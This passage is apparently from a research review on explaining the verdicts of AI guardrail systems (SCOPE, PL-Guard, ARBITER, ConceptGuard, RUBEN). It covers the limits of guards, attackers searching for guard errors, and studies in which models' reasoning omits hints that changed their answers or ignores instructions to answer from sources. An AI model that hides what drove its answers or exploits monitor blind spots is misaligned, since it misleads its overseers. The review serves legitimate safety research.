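The search starts with a program that has a single question covering the whole policy. When the program gets an example wrong, a stronger model reruns the code to find which answers would have to change to give the right verdict. This amounts to using a contrastive reason for repair, because it points to a badly worded question or a fault in the code. Other models then generate cases on which the program is likely to depart from the policy, including cases that target a single question whose wording has drifted from the clause it represents. A "teacher" model,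 Claude Opus 4.8, reads the full policy and labels each case. The case joins the training examples only if this label matches the one intended by the model that generated it.

Mazza and Levi tested models on four tasks. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, scored between 0.38 and 0.60 when it applied each policy directly, and between 0.78 and 0.87 when it ran SCOPE's programs. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, scored between 0.82 and 0.94 when it applied the policies directly with extended reasoning.

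The programs were also more consistent. On one task, two open models running a SCOPE program changed their answer at least once in five runs on 5% to 7% of the cases. GPT-5.5 did so on 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26%. Consistency helps because a reason is hard to contest if the verdict may change on the next run, but a badly worded question can also produce the same wrong answer every time.

SCOPE records the exact text that each question was applied to, so an auditor can check the relevant passage. PL-Guard's scores cover the whole exchange, but unlike SCOPE's bare labels, they show how unsure the model was. Finding a minimal reason may also take more work in SCOPE, because an early answer can determine which questions come next. Changing that answer may require asking the model a question that wasn't asked in the original run.

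Mazza and Levi acknowledge that a program is only as correct as the teacher's reading of the policy, and that formally verifying such programs is an open problem.

### Policies that no guard can enforce exactly

For some policies, no guard can always be right, even though better models should supply better facts. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that if a language model can produce every finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the set of forbidden outputs is decidable. The set is decidable if some algorithm can take any text, always finish, and correctly determine whether the text is forbidden.

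An algorithm that decides the set can serve as the guard. Conversely, if we have an exact guard, we can decide whether any given text is in the set by running the model on every prompt, with every sequence of random choices, until it produces that text, and then checking whether the guard blocks it.

If the set of forbidden texts is undecidable, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard made only finitely many errors, we could fix them with a list of corrections, and the corrected guard would decide the set. A guard that blocks every forbidden text must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

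Whether a text contains a banned phrase is decidable, but whether a program would ever delete a user's files is not, because no algorithm can predict what every program will do. A monitor can still enforce a ban on deleting those files exactly if it tracks the program as it runs and can stop each deletion before it happens. This favours guardrails like FORGE, which check an agent's actions, over those that check a text in advance.

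The theorem matters for explanations because it distinguishes the predicate a guard uses from the meaning its policy was written to capture. PL-Guard's verdicts are decidable because anyone with the grounding model can compute the scores and compare them with 0.5. A reason can therefore be exact about which outputs Phi-3 scores as harmful, but the policy is meant to cover outputs that are actually harmful.

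A guard might enforce the ban on file-deleting programs with a predicate it can compute, such as "the code contains a delete command". The theorem implies that any computable predicate disagrees with the ban on infinitely many programs. For each of these programs, a solver could produce a minimal reason for the wrong verdict in which every logical step is correct.

The ban also affects blocks and permissions differently. If a program deletes files, a record of its run up to the deletion is a reason to block it that anyone can check. But some harmless programs have no checkable reason to permit them, whatever reliable method of checking we choose. If they all had one, an algorithm could list every harmless program by trying all possible reasons in turn, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that no algorithm can.

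A more specific predicate might have been enough for PL-Guard to handle the record request, so the theorem doesn't explain that trouble. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a chatbot with a maximum output length, because such a chatbot can produce only finitely many texts. An exact guard for it therefore exists in principle, even if nobody knows how to build it.

A guard can also make errors on infinitely many texts and still be accurate in ordinary use, because the theorem sets no minimum on the average error. Some finite collection of texts covers more than 99% of what a model produces in practice. A guard that passes the permitted texts in that collection and blocks everything else would never let a forbidden text through, and it would wrongly block a permitted one less than 1% of the time. However, no general method can build such a guard for every policy.

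However, an attacker can look for those rare errors. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* therefore recommends that a policy defined by meaning or effect specify the error rate it tolerates, the expected use, and the kind of attacker it assumes. PL-Guard's error rate of one harmful answer in 200 was measured on XSTest's fixed list of prompts, and an attacker could choose different ones.

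## ARBITER: a guard model that gives its own reasons

PL-Guard and SCOPE break a policy into narrow questions and combine the answers with explicit rules or code. A trained guard model can instead read the whole text, write out its reasons and then give a verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one such guard, ARBITER. It labels users' prompts as safe or unsafe, so it can explain why a request never reached the chatbot, but it doesn't check the chatbot's answers.

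### Two hypotheses and a verdict

Suppose a user asks, "How do I kill a process that won't close?" ARBITER, a version of the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, takes these steps:

1. It writes the best case that the prompt is safe, perhaps that the user wants to close a frozen program.
2. It writes the best case that the prompt is unsafe, perhaps that "kill" refers to violence.
3. It compares the two cases in a short deliberation.
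4. It names the winner, "safe" or "unsafe".
5. It returns the label and an explanation. If the label is "unsafe", the explanation lists the exact words in the prompt that make it so. If the label is "safe", the explanation is always "safe prompt".

ARBITER therefore gives no reason for a permission apart from the deliberation.

In the earlier *GuardReasoner* (2025), Liu, Gao and colleagues trained a guard on reasoning that GPT-4o had written for about 127,000 examples. Each example given to GPT-4o included the correct label, and Islam and colleagues object that such reasoning only justifies a verdict fixed in advance. For ARBITER, the untrained Llama model wrote both hypotheses and the deliberation from the prompt alone. Unlike ARBITER, GuardReasoner also judges the chatbot's responses and detects refusals.

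ARBITER's training still ties the reasoning to the correct label. Ordinary training averages the error over every word of the output, so a one-word label counts for little beside the reasoning. Islam and colleagues average the error within each part of the output and then add up the parts:

L = L(label) + L(phrases) + 0.5 L(winner) + 0.2 L(alignment) + 0.1 L(reasoning) + 0.1 L(format)

The alignment term mainly pushes the model's internal representation of the deliberation towards that of the hypothesis with the correct label. This rewards deliberations that support the right answer, whether or not they describe how the model reached it. The phrases ARBITER lists have a similar limitation, because it learns them from a dataset marking the words that make each prompt unsafe. It could learn to list the right words without relying on them to choose its label.

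### Text that no rule anticipated

The best argument for such guards is that they can use context that nobody wrote a predicate for. A guard that reads the whole request can at least consider whether an official record belongs to someone else, which PL-Guard's predicates didn't cover. On the XSTest benchmark, ARBITER wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe prompts and missed 3% of unsafe ones. PL-Guard's XSTest figures aren't comparable, because they describe the chatbot's final answers.

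These guards also don't need to translate a message into logic, so they can read parts of it for which the policy has no variable. In An and colleagues' test, a judge that read the policies directly approved far more correct answers than AWS's checks did. Liu and colleagues say that written reasoning lets a guard recognise harms outside a fixed list of categories.

However, ARBITER learned its standard of safety from labelled examples, so its owner can't change that standard by editing a rule, as the shop could with its refund policy. It is also slow for a guard of its size, taking 0.66 seconds per prompt, about ten times as long as a comparable model that gives no reasoning.

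### Accuracy against other guards

Islam and colleagues trained three versions of ARBITER, each on a different dataset, and tested each version on all three datasets. The scores are F1 percentages for unsafe prompts. LEG is an earlier guard by two of the same researchers.

| Guard | AEGIS 2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 77.3 | 76.8 | – |
| WildGuard | 81.9 | 88.9 | – |
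| LEG-large, trained on AEGIS 2.0 | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| GuardReasoner, 8B | 83.1 | 89.0 | 74.8 |
| ARBITER, trained on AEGIS 2.0 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| ARBITER, trained on WildGuardMix | 81.9 | 89.1 | 68.0 |
| ARBITER, trained on ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Each version of ARBITER beats the 8B GuardReasoner on one of the three tests and loses on the other two, although GuardReasoner had the advantage of training on data from all three sources. Islam and colleagues report that ARBITER beats GuardReasoner on all three tests, which is true only if a different version is used for each.

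It is also unclear how much the written reasoning helps. The full method scored higher than a version with ordinary training and no reasoning in eight of nine comparisons. But under ordinary training, adding the two hypotheses lowered the score in eight of nine. The new way of averaging errors may therefore account for most of the gain. Testing a version with the new averaging and no reasoning would settle this, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

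### Removing the phrases

Islam and colleagues tested whether the listed phrases influenced the verdict by deleting them from prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged and running the model again. The table shows the average probability that each version assigned to "unsafe" on its own dataset.

| Version and test set | Original prompt | First phrase deleted | All phrases deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
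| AEGIS 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| ToxicChat | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

Across all nine combinations of version and test set, deleting every phrase lowered the average probability to between 0.19 and 0.56. The phrases clearly matter, but the test did not compare this with deleting an equal number of other words, so some of the drop may not be due to the choice of phrases. The 0.56 on WildGuardMix also suggests that the remaining text was often enough for an unsafe verdict, so the list probably left out some of the reasons for it.

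The deletion test doesn't cover the deliberation, for which the evidence is weaker. Two annotators read the reasoning for 200 prompts. The winner matched the final label in 99.5% of cases, but in about 15% the deliberation did not agree with that label, so a reader who relied on it would have misunderstood the verdict. Some deliberations may have been cut short, since Islam and colleagues limited them to 40 tokens (words or parts of words).

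### A removal test and a proof

A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) supports a much stronger claim than a removal test. The proof for the airline's refund message covers every other message that shares the facts in the reason. Islam and colleagues' test shows only how ARBITER responds to particular prompts when particular words are removed. To prove that a phrase is sufficient, they would have to show that ARBITER flags every possible prompt containing it, which would be a fault in the guard if the phrase were a word like "kill".

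The removal test is closer to a search for a contrastive reason, so it can reject a correct sufficient reason. The shop had two independent reasons to block its refund message, so deleting the late date would not have unblocked it. Under the removal test, the lateness would appear to have had no effect, even though the lateness and its rule together are a minimal reason.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different outputs and explanations for the same input, so a single run can't establish that an explanation is faithful. A rule layer always gives the same verdict for the same facts. But its proof covers only what happens after grounding, whereas a removal test on the text covers the whole guard, including how it interprets the text.

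### Asking for the smallest change

Another way to test a model's knowledge of its own decisions is to ask it what would have changed them. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues gave seven models simple prediction tasks, such as whether a house costs more than $1.5 million given its area and number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every input, so they knew the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

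They then asked each model to change an input so that the model would have predicted the opposite, and tested the changed input in a new conversation. In one condition the model could make any change, and in the other it had to make the smallest one that would work.

| | Any change | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reversed the prediction, income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
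| Answers that were exactly the smallest change, all tasks and models | 3% | 15% |
| Overshoot of OpenAI's o3 when its change worked, as a share of the largest possible change | 16% to 50% | 1% to 2% |

When the models could choose any change, they made changes so large that they revealed little. When o3 had to describe a house that it would price above $1.5 million, 46% of its answers were the largest house possible, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. When the models had to keep the change small, most of their answers on the income task didn't reverse the prediction. No model found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any task.

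Mayne and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations for the failures. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions were stable, and 91% of its failed answers on the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Arithmetic was not the obstacle for the stronger models, since o3 picked the closest of four inputs every time. But in the 30 reasoning traces the researchers read from a DeepSeek model, the model never tried to predict its own response and often wrote as if another model were making the prediction. Instructing it to predict its own response raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

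Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found similar failures with a different set of tasks. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to rewrite a word problem about a box of sweets so that the answer would be 25. The correct answer to its new version was 22, and the model itself answered 26. On these maths problems, most of the seven models succeeded less than 10% of the time. They did much better when the original request stayed in the conversation, where it could influence the new answer, so a fair test has to start a new conversation.

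Newer results show that model size helps with at least part of the task. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models judge whether a film review was positive and whether one sentence followed from another, then edit the text to reverse their own answer. On film reviews, the smallest Llama succeeded 3% of the time and the largest 82%, while the smallest Qwen succeeded 17% of the time and the largest 94%. Across both tasks, success rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

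This doesn't overturn the trade-off that Mayne and colleagues found. The edits generally stayed close to the original text, but nobody knows whether smaller ones would have worked, because there are too many possible edits to check. Reversing a review also requires less self-knowledge than finding the point at which a model's house-price prediction changes, because most readers would expect replacing "dull" with "enjoyable" to make a review more positive.

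Kalyvas and colleagues also had each model list the words behind its verdict, similar to ARBITER's phrases, and then edit only those words. Compared with just asking for an edit, this produced edits that more closely matched the words people had marked as important. But it worked worse in nine of 20 settings, including all six with the largest Qwen models, and better in the other 11. A list that looks right to a human reader may therefore be a poor guide to what would change the model's answer.

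### Whether written reasoning reflects the cause

Experiments with planted hints test whether a model's reasoning mentions something known to have affected its answer. The low rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 that Barez and colleagues cite come from the best known of these experiments, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Chen et al., 2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen et al. used six types of hint, and that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. A more detailed explanation is therefore not necessarily more likely to mention what affected the answer.

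Young repeated the design with 12 open models, 498 questions and 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Training type and model family predicted this rate better than size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a company that shows users only the final answer may be hiding the more faithful account. These rates are approximate, because three automatic ways of classifying the same cases gave overall results up to 12.9 points apart.

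A model can also write its reasoning after it has made its decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) proposes a test for this, which counts the reasoning as necessary only if altering it changes the answer. For ARBITER, a researcher could replace the deliberation with one that argues for the opposite verdict and see whether the winner changes. Islam and colleagues don't report such a test.

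Some evidence also supports self-explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. They made 11% to 37% fewer errors with the explanation, but 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

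*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found self-explanations less useful. It studied unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, where two Qwen models' explanations didn't help others predict what those models would do. The two studies' findings also differ on whether a model has special access to its own workings. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model's own explanation reduced errors by 2 to 4 percentage points more than one from another model. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and other models with the same training predicted it just as well. A guard's task partly resembles those in both studies, because it sorts prompts into two classes but has to read open-ended text.

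Karvonen and colleagues checked explanations by editing the prompt and sampling many new responses. In one test, a Qwen model had to pick two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned only the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, so its position had mattered far more than its popularity.

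The same method could show whether ARBITER's phrases explain a disputed block. An investigator could reword the prompt around a phrase, or reword the phrase without changing its meaning, and count how often the verdict changes. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a full investigation at $1 to $2, which is affordable for a user's appeal but not for every blocked prompt.

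## ConceptGuard: looking for rules inside the model

Rewording a prompt can show which words change ARBITER's verdict, but not how the model gets from the words to the verdict. ConceptGuard instead reads a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. It turns patterns in these numbers into named facts and applies explicit blocking rules to those facts, so its verdicts have minimal reasons, as the shop's refusals did. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) described the system under its earlier name.

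### Turning activations into named features

In the test, ConceptGuard reads 2,048 numbers for each token from one point in the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because the model spreads each idea over many numbers and uses each number for many ideas.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites such numbers as a longer list, here with 8,192 entries, and then rebuilds the originals from it. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt numbers and the use of many entries at once, so most entries are near zero for any token. Researchers call the entries features and hope that each stands for one recognisable idea.

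Aswal and Hudelot trained an autoencoder on 1,500 harmful prompts and then sorted its features:

1. They discarded features that were almost always inactive, which left 473.
2. GPT-4.1 read the 100 tokens on which each remaining feature was most active. This helped them separate 339 "junk" features, which respond to punctuation or stock phrases, from 134 "rich" ones, which respond to meaningful words.
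3. They assigned each rich feature to categories of harm, according to the prompts that activated it most.

One junk feature responded to the word "here" in a phrase that opened every training prompt, while a rich feature responded to words about crime, policing and evading the law.

The categories were poor names for the features, because every rich feature responded strongly to several categories, and 131 of the 134 responded to "Illegal and Dangerous Activities". The naming procedure also used only harmful prompts, so it would not reveal whether a feature that responds to talk of policing responds just as strongly to a harmless question about how to join the police.

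### Minimal reasons under two blocking rules

A feature "fires" on a token if its activation exceeds a threshold, typically about three standard deviations above its average. The facts of a case are 134 yes-or-no statements, one for each rich feature, recording whether that feature fired anywhere in the prompt.

The strictest rule blocks a prompt if any of the ten features fires. Each feature is then a minimal reason by itself. The only minimal correction is to silence all ten, since any one that still fired would block the prompt.

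Another rule blocks a prompt if at least *k* features fire. With *k* = 8, any eight of the ten form a minimal reason, and silencing any three reverses the verdict because only seven remain.

| Ten features fire | Any feature is enough | At least eight must fire |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasons for the block | 10, with one feature each | 45, with eight features each |
| Minimal corrections | 1, with ten features | 120, with three features each |

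Permissions are much harder to explain, as they were for GlassGate. Under the "any" rule, the only reason for a permission is that all 134 features were silent. Under the "at least eight" rule, a reason is a set of 127 silent features, which leaves at most seven that could fire. If three features fired, any 127 of the 131 silent ones form a reason, so there are about 11.7 million reasons. A count, such as "three features fired, and the rule blocks at eight," is a better explanation.

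The formula Aswal and Hudelot give for "at least *k*" doesn't match their description of it. The formula counts a feature once for every token on which it fires, so a single feature that fires on eight tokens would be enough for a block. A minimal reason would then be eight firings, possibly all of the same feature. Anyone reporting reasons from this system would have to check whether the code follows the formula or the description.

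ConceptGuard's best-performing rule requires eight different features to fire on the same token. An explanation based on this rule therefore points to a specific token in the prompt, which a reader can check. But the activations at that token also carry information from earlier tokens, so the token itself may not be what activated the features.

### How well the rules detect harmful prompts

Aswal and Hudelot tested the rules on 250 harmful prompts and 250 ordinary ones.

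| Method | Harmful prompts blocked | Safe prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B's own refusals | 21.6% | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 39.2% | 0% |
| Any feature fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least eight features fire | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least eight fire on one token | 78.8% | 21.6% |
| At least ten firings in total | 70.0% | 23.6% |
| All 134 features fire | 0% | 0% |

The "any" rule has the shortest reasons but is nearly useless, because it blocks safe prompts almost as often as harmful ones. The best rule catches twice as many harmful prompts as Llama Guard, but it also blocks more than a fifth of the safe ones. If one prompt in 100 were harmful, it would block about 79 harmful prompts and 2,138 safe ones in every 10,000, so about 96% of its blocks would be mistakes. These figures may be optimistic, because Aswal and Hudelot searched for the best settings and apparently chose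 them using the test prompts.

The autoencoder may be part of the problem. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* compares detectors that use a model's raw activations with detectors that use autoencoder features. It measures the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random safe one, so guessing would score 0.5. The features scored lower than the raw activations on all four models tested, which had 2 to 70 billion parameters. Scores ranged from 0.477 to 0.949 for the features and from 0.867 to 1.000 for the raw activations.

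The same project therefore uses raw activations to flag a prompt and autoencoder features to explain the flag. This detects more, but the explanation is no longer faithful, because the features it cites played no part in the decision. ConceptGuard's detector is weaker, but the reason it gives for a block is the actual reason.

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, compared a model's features on the same harmful request with and without the text meant to get it past the model's safeguards. Then, while the model was running, they adjusted the features that differed. Across four models, this method balanced safety and usefulness at least as well as other defences. It has no blocking rule, so there is no verdict for a solver to explain.

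### What such a reason covers

When the features in a minimal reason fire, ConceptGuard's rule is guaranteed to block the prompt. But the reason doesn't establish that a feature assigned to violent crime actually detects it.

It also doesn't explain how the model produces its output. When ConceptGuard blocks, it can force a fixed refusal, in which case the rule does cause what the user sees. When it permits, all the later layers of the model contribute to the answer, and ConceptGuard has no rules about them. The system's designers could add features from those layers, but a complete explanation would need rules for everything the model does.

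### Whether any set of rules could describe a model

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that a complete account of this kind is impossible:

1. Suppose that people can fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules describes its behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set is equivalent to an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules.
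4. Expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't cover everything the model does, which contradicts the supposition.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly those that rules can't capture.

The term "expert system" changes meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it includes every possible set of rules. The evidence for step 4 comes from systems that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down what they said. Those systems failed to match what language models do now, but this is weak evidence about rule sets that are far larger or come from another source, such as the model itself.

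A simple counterexample is a table with one rule for every prompt. A model's vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite, so the number of possible prompts is too, and with fixed arithmetic each prompt always gives the same next-token probabilities. The table would therefore reproduce the model exactly, and a person could read any single rule in it. But Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the table would need about 10⁵¹ rules for ten-token prompts alone.

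Such a table would be too large for anyone to read, but Cheng explicitly denies that size is the obstacle. Cheng argues that expert skill depends on many quantities that continuously affect one another, and that no number of discrete rules can express this. A computer running a language model, however, stores each quantity with a limited number of digits and combines them by arithmetic, and logic can express this arithmetic exactly.

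Theorists have found such translations for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) proves that one family of transformers, up to the step that turns scores into probabilities, has exactly the same expressive power as a particular logic. The proof relies on computers rounding very small numbers to zero because their precision is limited.

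*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows how large the formula produced by such a translation can get. It covers a simplified transformer in which each position in the text reads from only one other position. To describe one layer, the formula goes through the pairs of values that the two positions could hold. Llama 3.2 1B holds 2,048 numbers at each position. Even if each position held just two 16-bit numbers, it would have 2³² possible values, and there would be up to 2⁶⁴ (about 18 quintillion) pairs to consider.

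A shorter formula might still be useless to a reader, because its terms would be things like the 1,204th number in the network's ninth layer rather than the refunds and days in the airline's rule. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to supply better terms, but ConceptGuard's overlapping categories show that the attempt is still far from succeeding.

Cheng's conclusion would be too strong even if the five steps worked. The steps would show that rules miss something the model can do, but not that rules miss everything valuable about the model. Cheng also accepts that partial, local explanations are worth having, and explaining why a guardrail blocked a single output requires only a local explanation.

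### Computing a sufficient reason for a neural network

For a small network, the methods from the refund case work almost unchanged. Many networks use neurons that add up weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A solver can represent each of these neurons as a statement that one of the two cases holds. These statements replace the shop's rules, the input values replace its facts, and deletion tests the inputs one at a time.

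Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, give an example with three inputs, each between 0 and 1. On the input (0, 1, 1), the network gives class 1 a score of 15 and class 2 a score of 46, so it picks class 2. To test the first input, we fix the other two at 1 and let it vary:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the original input | 15 | 46 |
| Range when the first input varies | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 |

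Class 2 wins throughout, so the reason doesn't need to include the first input. Deletion would then test the second and third inputs in the same way.

The ranges in this example are easy to calculate because all the weights are positive. In general, *n* neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations of positive and non-positive sums, and the check on a single set of inputs is NP-complete. Deletion needs one such check for every input. The amount of computation this requires explains the lack of improvement since 2019 that Marques-Silva reports.

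Researchers therefore compute two weaker kinds of reason. One holds only near the original input. A set *X* of facts is sufficient within a distance ε of the case *x* if

D(y) = D(x) for every *y* that agrees with *x* on *X* and lies within ε of *x*.

Bassan and colleagues compute such reasons faster by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range for each score, wide enough to contain the original network's score. If a set of inputs guarantees the decision on the smaller network, it also guarantees it on the original. A set that fails on the smaller network might still pass on the original, so the method enlarges the network step by step and tests again. As with Acar and Goldweber's strict formulas, the approximation can err only by being too strict.

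*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that even these checks "do not yet scale to state-of-the-art models". The paper avoids much of the difficulty by using an easier type of network, which adds up the outputs of many small networks, each of which takes one input.

Distance is also an awkward measure for text. A small change to an image just makes some pixels slightly lighter or darker, but a small change to the numbers that represent a word usually gives numbers that match no word. A reason that holds near one message may therefore not cover any rewording of it.

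The other weaker kind of reason uses a sample of past decisions and requires no knowledge of the network. A set of facts counts as sufficient if every recorded case that shares them got the same verdict. Suppose a guard's log contains three prompts with the word "kill", all blocked. On that sample, "kill" is a sufficient reason for blocking, although the guard might permit a question about how to kill a frozen process. A larger sample would make such errors rarer but could not rule them out.

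### A transformer that a solver can check

Researchers have addressed the verification of transformers "only sparingly so far", according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026). Somani (2026) went further than most in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, working with a network the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The task was to choose whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a quotation.

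Somani first had to rebuild the network by replacing operations that solvers handle badly and substituting short programs for some of the attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to read. Somani kept all other parts frozen while adjusting how the programs' output fed into the network. The resulting circuit had only three links between the input and the choice of quotation mark.

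On 1,280 specified prompts, exact calculation confirmed four properties in about 67 seconds:

- The circuit always made the same choice as a simple reference program.
- Changes that were irrelevant to the task never altered the choice.
- Each of the three links was necessary, because removing it changed the choice on 640 prompts.
- The choice survived any change of up to 0.01 in each of the circuit's final internal numbers.

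The last property covers infinitely many changes but needs only a short calculation. The score of each token *t* is a weighted sum of the final numbers, with weights uₜ. If each number changes by at most ε, the lead of the chosen token *y* over *t* can shrink by at most

ε × ‖u_y − uₜ‖₁,

where the last factor is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. The choice is safe if the lead is larger than this. In the closest case, the final numbers could each change by 0.01515 before the choice was at risk.

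The proof covers only the choice between two tokens on the listed prompts, and it doesn't apply to the original network. Somani found a counterexample outside the list. Results were much worse on a nearly identical task with brackets, where a circuit extracted from the network was exact only if it kept all 144 attention heads.

Earlier experiments on a network with about 8,000 parameters show why Somani froze the other parts. After Somani installed a readable program in that network and retrained it normally, the network did the task correctly but had learned to bypass the program. Explaining the network's outputs by reading the program would have identified the wrong cause, even though the program gave the right answers.

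### RUBEN: rules found by testing

Researchers can also find rules about a model's behaviour by running it many times, without looking inside it. *RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that retrieve documents before they answer. It finds minimal sets of documents that cause a given kind of output.

Suppose the airline's chatbot retrieves five passages from the company's policies and promises a refund. An engineer writes a test for the output, such as "the answer promises a refund". RUBEN runs the chatbot on different combinations of the passages. A set of passages is a rule if the output passes the test whenever the chatbot is given the whole set, no matter which of the other retrieved passages are included. A rule is minimal if no smaller subset of it is also a rule.

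This closely resembles a sufficient reason, but confirming it takes more work. A solver can cover all the remaining possibilities with one proof, whereas RUBEN has to run the model on each combination because an added passage might undo the effect of the others. To confirm that two of the five passages always lead to a refund promise, RUBEN needs the results for all eight combinations that contain both.

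RUBEN saves time by starting with all the sources and working down to smaller combinations. If a combination fails the test, none of its subsets can be a rule, so RUBEN skips them. In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) found that ten sources, which have 1,024 possible combinations, still took about 500 runs on average. They regard ten as the practical limit, unless only a few sources matter and the user can test the sources in groups.

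Another test checked the rules against questions that should require two particular sources. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each answered 50 such questions, with three supposedly irrelevant sources added. The search found nearly all the expected rules, but also many unexpected ones, in which a model answered correctly without having both required sources. Sometimes one of the added sources helped. For example, one question asked whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first, and a source that dated some early Beastie Boys songs could replace the one about the band's founding.

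In other cases the models answered from memory, against their instructions. This can produce misleading rules, because the software returns "N/A" without running the model when there are no sources. If a model gives the same answer from memory whatever sources it receives, each source by itself will appear to be a minimal rule, even if it is irrelevant. Running the model once with no sources would reveal the problem.

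A rule from RUBEN holds for one model, one question and one set of sources. Within those limits, it is better evidence than the result of deleting ARBITER's phrases from a prompt, because RUBEN checks a set of sources in every combination with the others. The rule can still change between runs. In Rorseth and colleagues' tests, repeating each run up to ten times and taking the majority answer made little difference, but other questions might be less stable.

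For the airline, RUBEN could partly explain why the chatbot promised a refund, which the rule layer doesn't. If the passage on denied boarding were a minimal rule, the engineer would know which text to examine or rewrite, but not whether the chatbot had misread an exception in that passage, copied a phrase from it or merely reacted to the word "refund".
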